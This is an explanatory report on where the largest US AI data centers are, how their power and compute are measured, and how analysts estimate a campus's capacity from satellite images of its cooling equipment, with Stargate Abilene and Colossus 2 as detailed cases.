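# Where US and Chinese AI Compute Is Located, and How Detectable and Exposed It Is

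## What an AI data center is, how its size is measured, and why its location matters

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings under one operator, that houses chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites to develop AI models and run them for customers. The chips' computing capacity is called "compute". Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, China has the second-largest share, and some of the newest large projects are in the Persian Gulf. The biggest sites need as much electricity as a city. Writers on national security have begun to discuss them as possible targets of sabotage and attack.

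Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts buildings as one data center when they share a hardware owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, though the distance is a rule of thumb. The buildings don't have to be networked together. A large site with several buildings is also called a campus.

### The parts of a data center

The chips sit in data halls, in metal cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips, stands a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 100 American homes use, while racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack the chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, but this concentrates more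 heat than fans and air conditioning can remove. A liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to water, which carries it out of the hall.

Data centers commonly release heat outdoors in one of two ways. Some use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration units with rows of fans. These use less water than cooling towers but more electricity. Both have to stand in the open air, usually beside the building or on its roof.

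Electricity from the public grid arrives through a substation. Many operators also generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, because they cannot get a grid connection fast enough. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the buildings. The plans for one Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic list 238 of them. Fiber-optic cables connect the campus to its users and to other data centers.

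Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI, shows how large an AI data center can be. It covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), and Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

### Training and inference

During training, a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading language model at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time by dividing the work among hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests, each of which takes about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations. Developers also run many experiments,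 which together use several times as much compute as the final training runs.

Inference is easy to spread across sites, since any site with spare chips and a copy of the model can answer a request. Training is harder to split because the chips all work on one model and have to keep exchanging results, and Epoch AI notes that a network between distant data centers adds points where a run can fail. A single site may also cost less to build, partly because the company needs regulatory approval in only one place. In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that training at single sites would remain the norm for another two years, but called this far from clear.

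Electricity needs, by contrast, favor spreading AI compute across several sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues calculated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that if past growth continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility uses. Ostrovsky points out that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Companies may therefore come to train one model across several data centers linked by fiber, and anyone who wanted to inspect or stop such a project would have to deal with each site.

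Distance from customers matters little, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes something like 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Companies can therefore build where power is available. The need for power also favors large countries. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 50% in France, and 90% in Britain.

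### Units of size

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW). Total facility power adds what cooling, lighting and power conversion need. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility power / IT power

A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 MW in total. Operators usually report PUE as an average of energy used over a period, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is more useful for sizing a site, because cooling equipment has to cope with the hottest days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. These figures describe capacity. Average consumption is typically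 60% to 80% of capacity, because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

To get from chips to megawatts, Epoch AI uses a simple product:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the factor 1.14 covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. At 100 kilowatts, the 72-chip rack uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. With the 1.14 factor, 100,000 such chips need roughly 160 MW of IT power. The whole facility needs about 190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, and about 220 MW at 1.4. Colossus, the Memphis data center that led the world in March 2025, comes close to this estimate. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW according to Pilz and colleagues, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

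Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by number of chips, because one chip may be several times as fast as another. One H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on the 8-bit numbers that most leading training runs use. A site's size in H100e is the combined peak speed of its chips divided by that figure.

Sites can rank differently by megawatts than by H100e. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, a newer Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. It listed Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H100e. New Carlisle ranked second in the world by power but third by compute, because Abilene had more computing capacity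 with less power.

The H100e reflects peak arithmetic speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported an index that includes them. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country's share of computing capacity in H100e is therefore only a rough guide to how much AI it can run.

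### World totals and national shares

At the end of November 2026, the Epoch AI database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and about 20.4 GW of total facility power. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates the sites' power mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the sites in the database held 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

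Part of the remainder is in data centers that opened before 2024, most of which the database excludes by design. There are also many sites under 100 MW, which attract little attention individually but could add up to a significant amount. Coverage is much better in the United States than elsewhere, so the list of sites is not a reliable basis for estimating national shares.

These numbers go out of date quickly. When the database launched in late 2025, it covered 13 sites, all American, with about 2.5 million H100e, or about 15% of the chips that manufacturers had delivered by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

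Estimates of the world total start from chip sales. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million H100e, needing over 10 GW in total. By the middle of the year, Ostrovsky put the total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW. To estimate power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, since less than half of a data center's electricity reaches the chips. Sales run somewhat ahead of use because delivered chips take time to install.

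The most recent estimate of the split between countries dates from October 27, 2026 and is based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The Chinese figure is less certain because estimates of the chips smuggled into the country through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues found about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but their dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The drop in China's share may reflect the change in method as much as any real change.

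Ownership figures look similar but don't measure where compute is located. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). American companies own data centers abroad, and the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing time that Chinese companies rent outside China. The October estimate is the better source for questions about geography.

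### Why strategists ask where the compute is

Much of the strategic interest in these buildings goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It predicts that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A threatened power would warn that it could sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. Because each side could do this to the other, the threat would deter both from seeking such dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM works only if AI projects are visible and hard to protect. The paper argues that they are, because satellites can see the sites and their owners can't easily defend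 or bury them. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the buildings are so large and give off so much heat that putting them underground would be very difficult. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers far from cities, but does not advocate attacking them. Critics doubt that such threats would deter a determined state.

Whether AI projects are visible and hard to protect depends on the particular sites, which raise three separate questions. The first is where the sites are and why their builders chose those locations. The second is detectability, meaning how easily an outsider can find a site, estimate its size and tell whether it is running. The third is exposure, meaning how easily a conventional (non-nuclear) attack could reach the site, given its distance from borders and coasts and the defenses around it.

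How easily a data center can be detected is separate from how easily it can be attacked. A campus far inland can be obvious in any commercial satellite image but out of reach of most weapons. A modest building near a hostile country's coast may be easy to hit, even though it is hard to identify as a data center. Finding a site also doesn't reveal what it is used for. AI companies rent much of their compute, and Epoch AI warns that the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. A state that wanted to stop a particular AI project would therefore have to learn which buildings the project was using.

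## The largest American campuses and why they were built where they are

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI knows of are all in the United States, each in a different state. The table shows them as of November 30, 2026. The last column gives the IT power that Epoch AI expects each to have once construction ends.

| Site | State | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e | Expected IT power (MW) |
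|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 (2027) |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 (complete) |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 (2028) |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 636 (complete) |

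Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in the database, more than any other state. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

The order of the top two by power could easily be wrong. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had added 300 MW to Colossus 2. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is more certain, because it has 1.45 times the H100e of Abilene and Epoch AI expects most compute estimates for record-size sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value.

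Prometheus has the least certain figure of the five. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counted 471 MW from drone video taken at the end of August. The other 205 MW come from planning documents indicating that two gas power plants at the campus would be fully running by November 30. If either plant is late, Prometheus probably ranks behind Fairwater Atlanta. Abilene's total also includes an estimate. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings (618 MW), and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two would open in early November.

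Rankings also depend on what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks about 5,000 data centers, groups campuses together when fast links let a company train a model across them. According to *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, two groups of Google campuses ranked highest by that method at the start of 2026, one around Omaha and Council Bluffs and the other around Columbus, Ohio. New Carlisle came fourth. The Columbus group had more than 1 GW, though only about half of it served AI. Google has no site in the table above, partly because Epoch AI lists more than a dozen Google campuses separately.

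Five companies own the chips at the five sites, but one AI developer can use more than one site. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and rents capacity at Colossus 2, while OpenAI uses Abilene and probably part of Fairwater Atlanta. These arrangements can change much faster than the buildings. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 2 and its older neighbor Colossus 1, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

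### How concentrated the capacity is

Together the five sites have 4,419 MW of IT power, which is 28% of the 15.7 GW in the database, although they make up 5% of its sites. The entries for Colossus 2 and Prometheus are doubtful, but using their earlier figures would only lower the share to 26%.

The five sites' share of the world's AI compute is a good deal smaller, because the database covers only about 46% of that compute. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so each site it adds tends to raise the total without changing the top five. If the five sites' share of compute is about the same as their share of power, they hold 28% of that 46%, or roughly 13% of the world total. Given the uncertainty in coverage, the range is 8% to 22%. The true figure may be somewhat higher than this estimate, because the newest sites tend to have chips that do more work per watt.

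Colossus 2 has 8% of the tracked power and, by the same reasoning, about 4% of the world's compute, so no single campus holds a large part of the total. A single developer, however, may depend on two or three campuses for most of its work. The ranking doesn't show how much any developer depends on one campus, because several customers can share a campus and, according to Epoch AI, a company may not use all the servers at a site as a single training cluster even when a network connects them. Epoch AI also thinks it has probably missed at least one site that was once the largest, possibly outside the United States.

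### How fast the record is growing

In August 2024 the largest site was Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 in February 2025, and New Carlisle reached 300,000 that June. Colossus 2 passed 1.1 million in June 2026. Epoch AI calculated the seven-month doubling time, equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year, by fitting a line to the records up to May 2026. The November 2026 figure for Colossus 2 is 18 times the August 2024 record, which gives a slightly faster doubling time of about six and a half months.

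The fit has only about ten data points, each with its own error. When Epoch AI added random errors of a realistic size in 1,000 simulations, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1 times at the 95th. Later research has also overturned some of the records. The June 2026 analysis put Prometheus in first place twice that spring, but Epoch AI has since cut its estimates for the site so much that, under the new estimates, Prometheus never led.

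Power at the largest site has grown more slowly than compute, doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the two growth rates shows that the largest sites get about 40% more compute from each megawatt every year. Better chips therefore account for part of the growth in compute.

Builders tend to run late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the five sites in the table to pass 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. Its later estimates imply that New Carlisle passed 1 GW around March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still below 1 GW at the end of November, even assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch's forecast of 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026 was close.

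Epoch AI's June analysis found that no site was likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expected several very large campuses to then return the size of the largest site to its earlier trend, including Hyperion, which Meta is building at Holly Ridge, Louisiana. The forecast for Hyperion has since slipped. In June, Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100e there at the start of 2028, but its *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, projects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029.

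Microsoft's Fairwater campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, may become the largest by power. It had 369 MW of IT power in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028, which comes to about 2.7 GW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. This projection, too, is lower than an earlier one, as Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027. Even so, the five largest planned sites (Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion, New Carlisle, a Stargate campus in New Mexico and Colossus 2) would have about 9.5 GW of IT power combined, more than twice what the top five have now.

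### Memphis: power within months

The need for that much electricity, and the long wait for it, explain more about where these campuses are than any other factor. Memphis is the clearest case. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wanted to start its first large cluster in 2024, but utilities' timelines suggested a wait of years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy data company Cleanview. SpaceXAI brought in mobile gas generators instead, and Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first of them arrived. Cleanview compares this with waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the eastern United States.

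The company also saved time by putting Colossus 1 in an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park. Lockwood notes in *AI datacenters* that it stands beside a 1.1 GW gas power plant. The site had 150 MW of grid power by May 2025, and Cleanview concluded from satellite images that it had 300 MW a year later. As the grid supply grew, the company removed most of the temporary turbines. Aerial photographs had shown 35 at the peak, although the original permit covered 15. In May 2026, 12 remained.

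Colossus 2 repeats the approach at several times the size. Baxtel's trade directory entry *xAI* reports that the company paid $80 million for a warehouse of about 1 million square feet in south Memphis and two neighboring plots. It later added another former warehouse just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the grounds of an old Duke Energy power plant nearby. In mid-May 2026, when Colossus 2 had no grid power, Cleanview counted about 59 gas turbines at the old plant, with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 GW.

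Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have put the turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get approval sooner, though this is a guess. Mississippi's environmental regulator lets turbines on trailers run for up to a year without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law allows no such exemption, and in April 2026 it joined the civil rights organization NAACP and another environmental group in a lawsuit over the turbines. The regulator had approved 41 permanent generators a month earlier, and the center has appealed that decision too.

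The first chips at Colossus 2 were running in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began beside the warehouse. Abilene and New Carlisle, where builders started on open ground, each took about 16 months to reach the same stage. Building this quickly is expensive, and in April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

### Abilene: an early grid connection

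Part of the Abilene campus's grid connection was in place before construction began. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a 200 MW substation there dates from 2022, two years before land clearing began for the first two buildings. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply both buildings. A second substation, rated at 1 GW, was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025. By then, workers were installing ten gas turbines on the site.

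Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that by April 2026 the campus was running on both on-site gas and grid power, some of it from local wind farms. At least three of the seven American sites in the Stargate program will have their own gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Among the others, the Michigan site will take all its power from the local utility, and the one at Port Washington, Wisconsin, is supposed to get 70% from solar, wind and batteries.

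Other large projects are clustered around Abilene. OpenAI planned to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of total facility power but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Across the county line, the developer Vantage is building another Stargate campus with its own gas supply and about 2 GW of planned capacity. Together, the three projects would need about 4.1 GW, close to twice the planned size of New Carlisle. Because they have different developers and tenants, it is hard to tell from a list of individual sites how much AI compute this part of Texas may hold by the end of 2028.

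### New Carlisle: room for 32 buildings

Amazon's Indiana campus stands on former farmland. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives its area as 1,200 acres (4.9 square kilometers) and its planned power as 2.2 GW. A large, open tract suits Amazon's design, which needs more buildings than Abilene's for the same power. The 18 buildings running in October 2026 averaged 58 MW of IT power each, compared with 103 MW for each of Abilene's eight. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* forecasts that another 14 Amazon buildings will open by March 2028. By June 2026, Amazon had cleared the land for them directly south of the existing rows.

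Northern Indiana's cooler weather probably did not decide Amazon's choice of site. Amazon cools these buildings with outside air, but Epoch AI compared satellite images of the two places and found that Amazon uses the same type of building in warmer Mississippi.

The builders and outside observers disagree about how quickly the campus went up, or at least they count from different starting points. DataCenterNews dates the start of construction to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's satellite images show land clearing in February 2024, and it estimates that the seven buildings were operating by June 2025. The longer period is better for comparing sites because Epoch AI measures the others in the same way.

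### Land, taxes and local consent

The price of land can hardly have influenced these decisions. The $80 million for the Memphis warehouse and plots was about 0.2% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August 2026. In Wisconsin, Baxtel lists three Microsoft purchases totaling 1,048 acres and $175.7 million, also about 0.2% of the projected cost of the campus. Delay is far more expensive, since one month of Anthropic's rent in Memphis is more than 15 times what the Colossus 2 property cost. A company in that position has good reason to pay for a site it can use immediately rather than look for a cheaper one.

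This helps explain why so many of the sites had an earlier industrial owner or purpose. Much of the Wisconsin land had belonged to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which bought it in 2017 for a factory that created 1,454 of the 10,000 jobs planned. A Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation.

Tax relief probably matters less than access to power in the choice of a site. It is common for American states and counties to offer it to data centers. Crusoe, which built Abilene, has a tax abatement agreement for another Texas campus, Goodnight. Such relief may sway the choice between two sites with similar access to power, but it is less likely to make up for a wait of several years for power.

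Local opposition can rule a place out. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Stargate campus in Michigan. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data center because of unanswered questions, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

### Louisiana: buildings that wait for power

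At Hyperion, construction has moved ahead of the electricity supply. Three buildings were complete by September 2026, with their cooling equipment nearly in place, and several more had roofs. None of the buildings was running in late November. Epoch AI bases its forecast on gas plants that the utility Entergy Louisiana is adding. Two plants next to the campus, due by the end of 2028, would support 1,117 MW of IT power, and another nearby in 2029 would bring the total to 2,064 MW. Some buildings could start earlier if Meta finds temporary power, as the Memphis operator did.

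Meta itself plans a much larger campus, with 5 GW of IT capacity, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a press release from Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency. Under its agreement with Entergy, Meta will fund seven new gas plants and three large batteries, and pay the full cost of the infrastructure over 20 years. The head of the agency said that companies choose Louisiana for its speed. The state has an interest in saying so, but the utility agreement is harder to dismiss, since few companies would take on a 20-year obligation for a site whose power they didn't need. Meta has also secured room to grow by buying about 1,400 acres next to its original 2,250, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*.

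### Northern Virginia, Ohio and Georgia

The older American data center cluster, in Northern Virginia, grew instead around exchange points where networks pass traffic to one another, which internet companies set up there in the 1990s. Data center operators thought it was worth paying to be close to these connections, because a few thousandths of a second can matter for a website or a bank's payment system. Each new arrival made the area more useful to the next one. Operators also had ready customers in the federal agencies and large businesses around Washington.

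The largest AI sites need power far more than they need short network paths, and years of growth have made power scarce in Northern Virginia. Even so, Virginia has as many sites in the Epoch AI database as Ohio, though none of them is among the five largest.

Established clusters still have some advantages. Meta's Prometheus runs the length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have data centers. GlobeSt reports that Meta began it as a conventional data center in 2017 and shifted its focus to AI in early 2025. To add capacity quickly, Meta uses space in other companies' buildings and has put chips in weatherproof tents. The tents depend on new gas plants beside them, so the grid alone evidently could not supply enough power.

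Fiber also matters, mainly because it lets companies use power from more places. Microsoft spread its Fairwater network over several regions to get enough electricity, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when the Atlanta site opened. That site connects directly to the one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, and Microsoft intends to train models across both. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the data center company QTS built the Georgia campus and leases it to Microsoft, so Microsoft could move into a project already under way. Land clearing there began in April 2023, two and a half years before the first buildings opened.

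### Whether protection from attack played a part

None of these accounts mentions protection from military attack as a reason for choosing a site. Microsoft cited access to power and Louisiana's officials cited speed, while the disputes in Memphis are about generators and air permits. This is weak evidence that protection played no part, because companies rarely publish their security planning and have no reason to discuss it in a permit application.

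The companies behind four of the seven campuses probably did not give much weight to the danger of attack when choosing where to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises building far from cities, but the two Colossus sites are in Memphis, Prometheus is on the edge of Columbus and Fairwater Atlanta is in a suburb. Abilene, New Carlisle and Holly Ridge fit the advice better, though the need for land and power is enough to explain their locations. All seven campuses are well away from the ocean coasts, which may protect them whether or not anyone planned it.

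Microsoft told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its new data center was in Fayetteville but declined to be more specific (*Microsoft’s newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus*, 2025). The newspaper then requested local government records, which pointed to the only suitable site with a permit.

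## Reading a campus from ordinary satellite pictures: Abilene in Texas and Ajman in the UAE

The Atlanta newspaper located Microsoft's campus from local government records. Analysts who follow many sites usually combine such records with optical imagery, meaning satellite or aerial pictures made with reflected sunlight. Anyone can buy these pictures, and some are free. They are good evidence of what a company has built, fair evidence of how much power the site can use, and poor evidence of which chips are inside.

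### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually first learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. For example, after a New York Times article mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite pictures of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched the ones Amazon had built in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in the business park at New Albany, the researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

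If the pictures don't settle the location, a permit may give a street address, but addresses need checking too. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) compared addresses from commercial records with high-resolution pictures and a public map of building outlines to check whether each fell on a plausible building. It warns that the pictures can be out of date, that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that the newest sites may not appear.

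It is less clear whether analysts could find data centers without a lead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, this may not be feasible because the buildings can look too generic. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that, in a small experiment, an automated image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, the largest of which had 3.2 MW. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms, and recognizing known data centers doesn't show how many.

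### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall and a warehouse both look like large boxes with flat, pale roofs. A warehouse typically has trucks and loading bays along its edges and little else. An AI data center usually has cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI treats this combination as distinctive.

The cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are also rectangular but have no fans, and stand in evenly spaced rows along the walls. An American substation looks like a gray slab with metal frames, boxes and cables on it. None of these features is conclusive alone. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a substation beside a data hall may serve a neighboring factory, and that a data center's main power plant may be too far away to appear in the picture.

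Cooling is the most useful of these signs because AI data centers need an unusual amount of cooling equipment for their size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10 MW of AI equipment fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building is unusual. This sign doesn't help identify a 1 MW data center, which can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel.

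How much an analyst can see depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures with pixels 10 meters wide. A large cooling fan, 5.5 meters across, is about half a pixel wide in them. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, the same fan is 11 pixels wide.

| What the analyst is looking for | Resolution needed |
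|---|---|
| Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs | 10 m |
| Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | 50 cm or finer |
| Individual fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or finer |
| Number and type of chips | Not visible from outside |

Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of a site can cost several thousand dollars. Analysts therefore tend to follow construction in free pictures and buy sharper ones when they need to count equipment.

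### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to match the heat its chips produce. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good proxy for it.

To make the estimate, an analyst identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the units. Epoch AI has built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It gives the capacity of a unit from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas then lead to the power of the site:

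IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the same equipment also removes. It is between 1 and the peak PUE.

For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is within 1% of the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit separately lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers assume 3 gallons a minute for each ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per cooling-tower ton, so this flow implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW.

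This confirms the capacity of the towers but not the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building there 79 MW of IT power. With an overhead of no more than 1.2, the formula alone would give at least 175 MW for the seven towers, more than twice as much. Epoch AI presumably allows for a good deal of spare cooling in Omaha or gives more weight to other evidence.

The last step is from power to chips:

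Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

This formula rearranges the earlier one for IT power and shows the server overhead separately. Where Epoch AI has no better figure, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then uses 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 MW of IT power supports about 57,000 such chips.

The power per chip depends on the type of chip, which satellite pictures don't show. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI guesses it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The three buildings running in Omaha have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI credits them with about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e because it assumes that Google filled the later ones with newer chips. It projects about 300,000 and 400,000 H100e for two more buildings of the same power, due in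 2028. An analyst who looked only at power would give all five the same computing capacity, although the newest may have ten times as much as the oldest.

### Abilene: six estimates for one building

Stargate Abilene is one of the best-documented campuses in the world. Epoch AI has six estimates of its total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. For all eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, and the 147 MW estimate gives just under 1.2 GW, in line with the planned size of the campus.

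The figure for IT power is 103 MW per building, exactly one-sixth of the 618 MW that Oracle reported for six buildings. Epoch AI notes that the 103 MW matches a figure that Crusoe, the builder, had reported earlier. The agreement between the two companies' numbers is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much analysts can learn by counting fans.

Epoch AI believes that the first building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That comes to about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or about 148 kilowatts per rack of 72. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, but Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single chips. Someone who took the name literally would estimate twice the site's actual computing capacity.

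Epoch AI relied more on pictures to date the construction. It puts the start of land clearing at the end of May 2024. In late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers and looked almost finished. By September 26, cars stood in neat rows beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI concluded that only Building 1 was fully running, although Crusoe described the campus's first phase, which includes both buildings, as live on September 30. The date for Building 2, December 24, comes from a state filing, and a mid-January picture is consistent with it.

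A building can look finished well before it is in use. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene appeared complete on March 24, 2026, but few cars were parked beside them. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, the power of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 opened around May 23.

The early November date for the last two buildings is less well supported. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 looked in March about as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had needed another seven months to open. The seven-month figure is right only if Building 3 opened in April. The same log has a late May date, which would make it eight months and move Building 8's opening to the second half of November.

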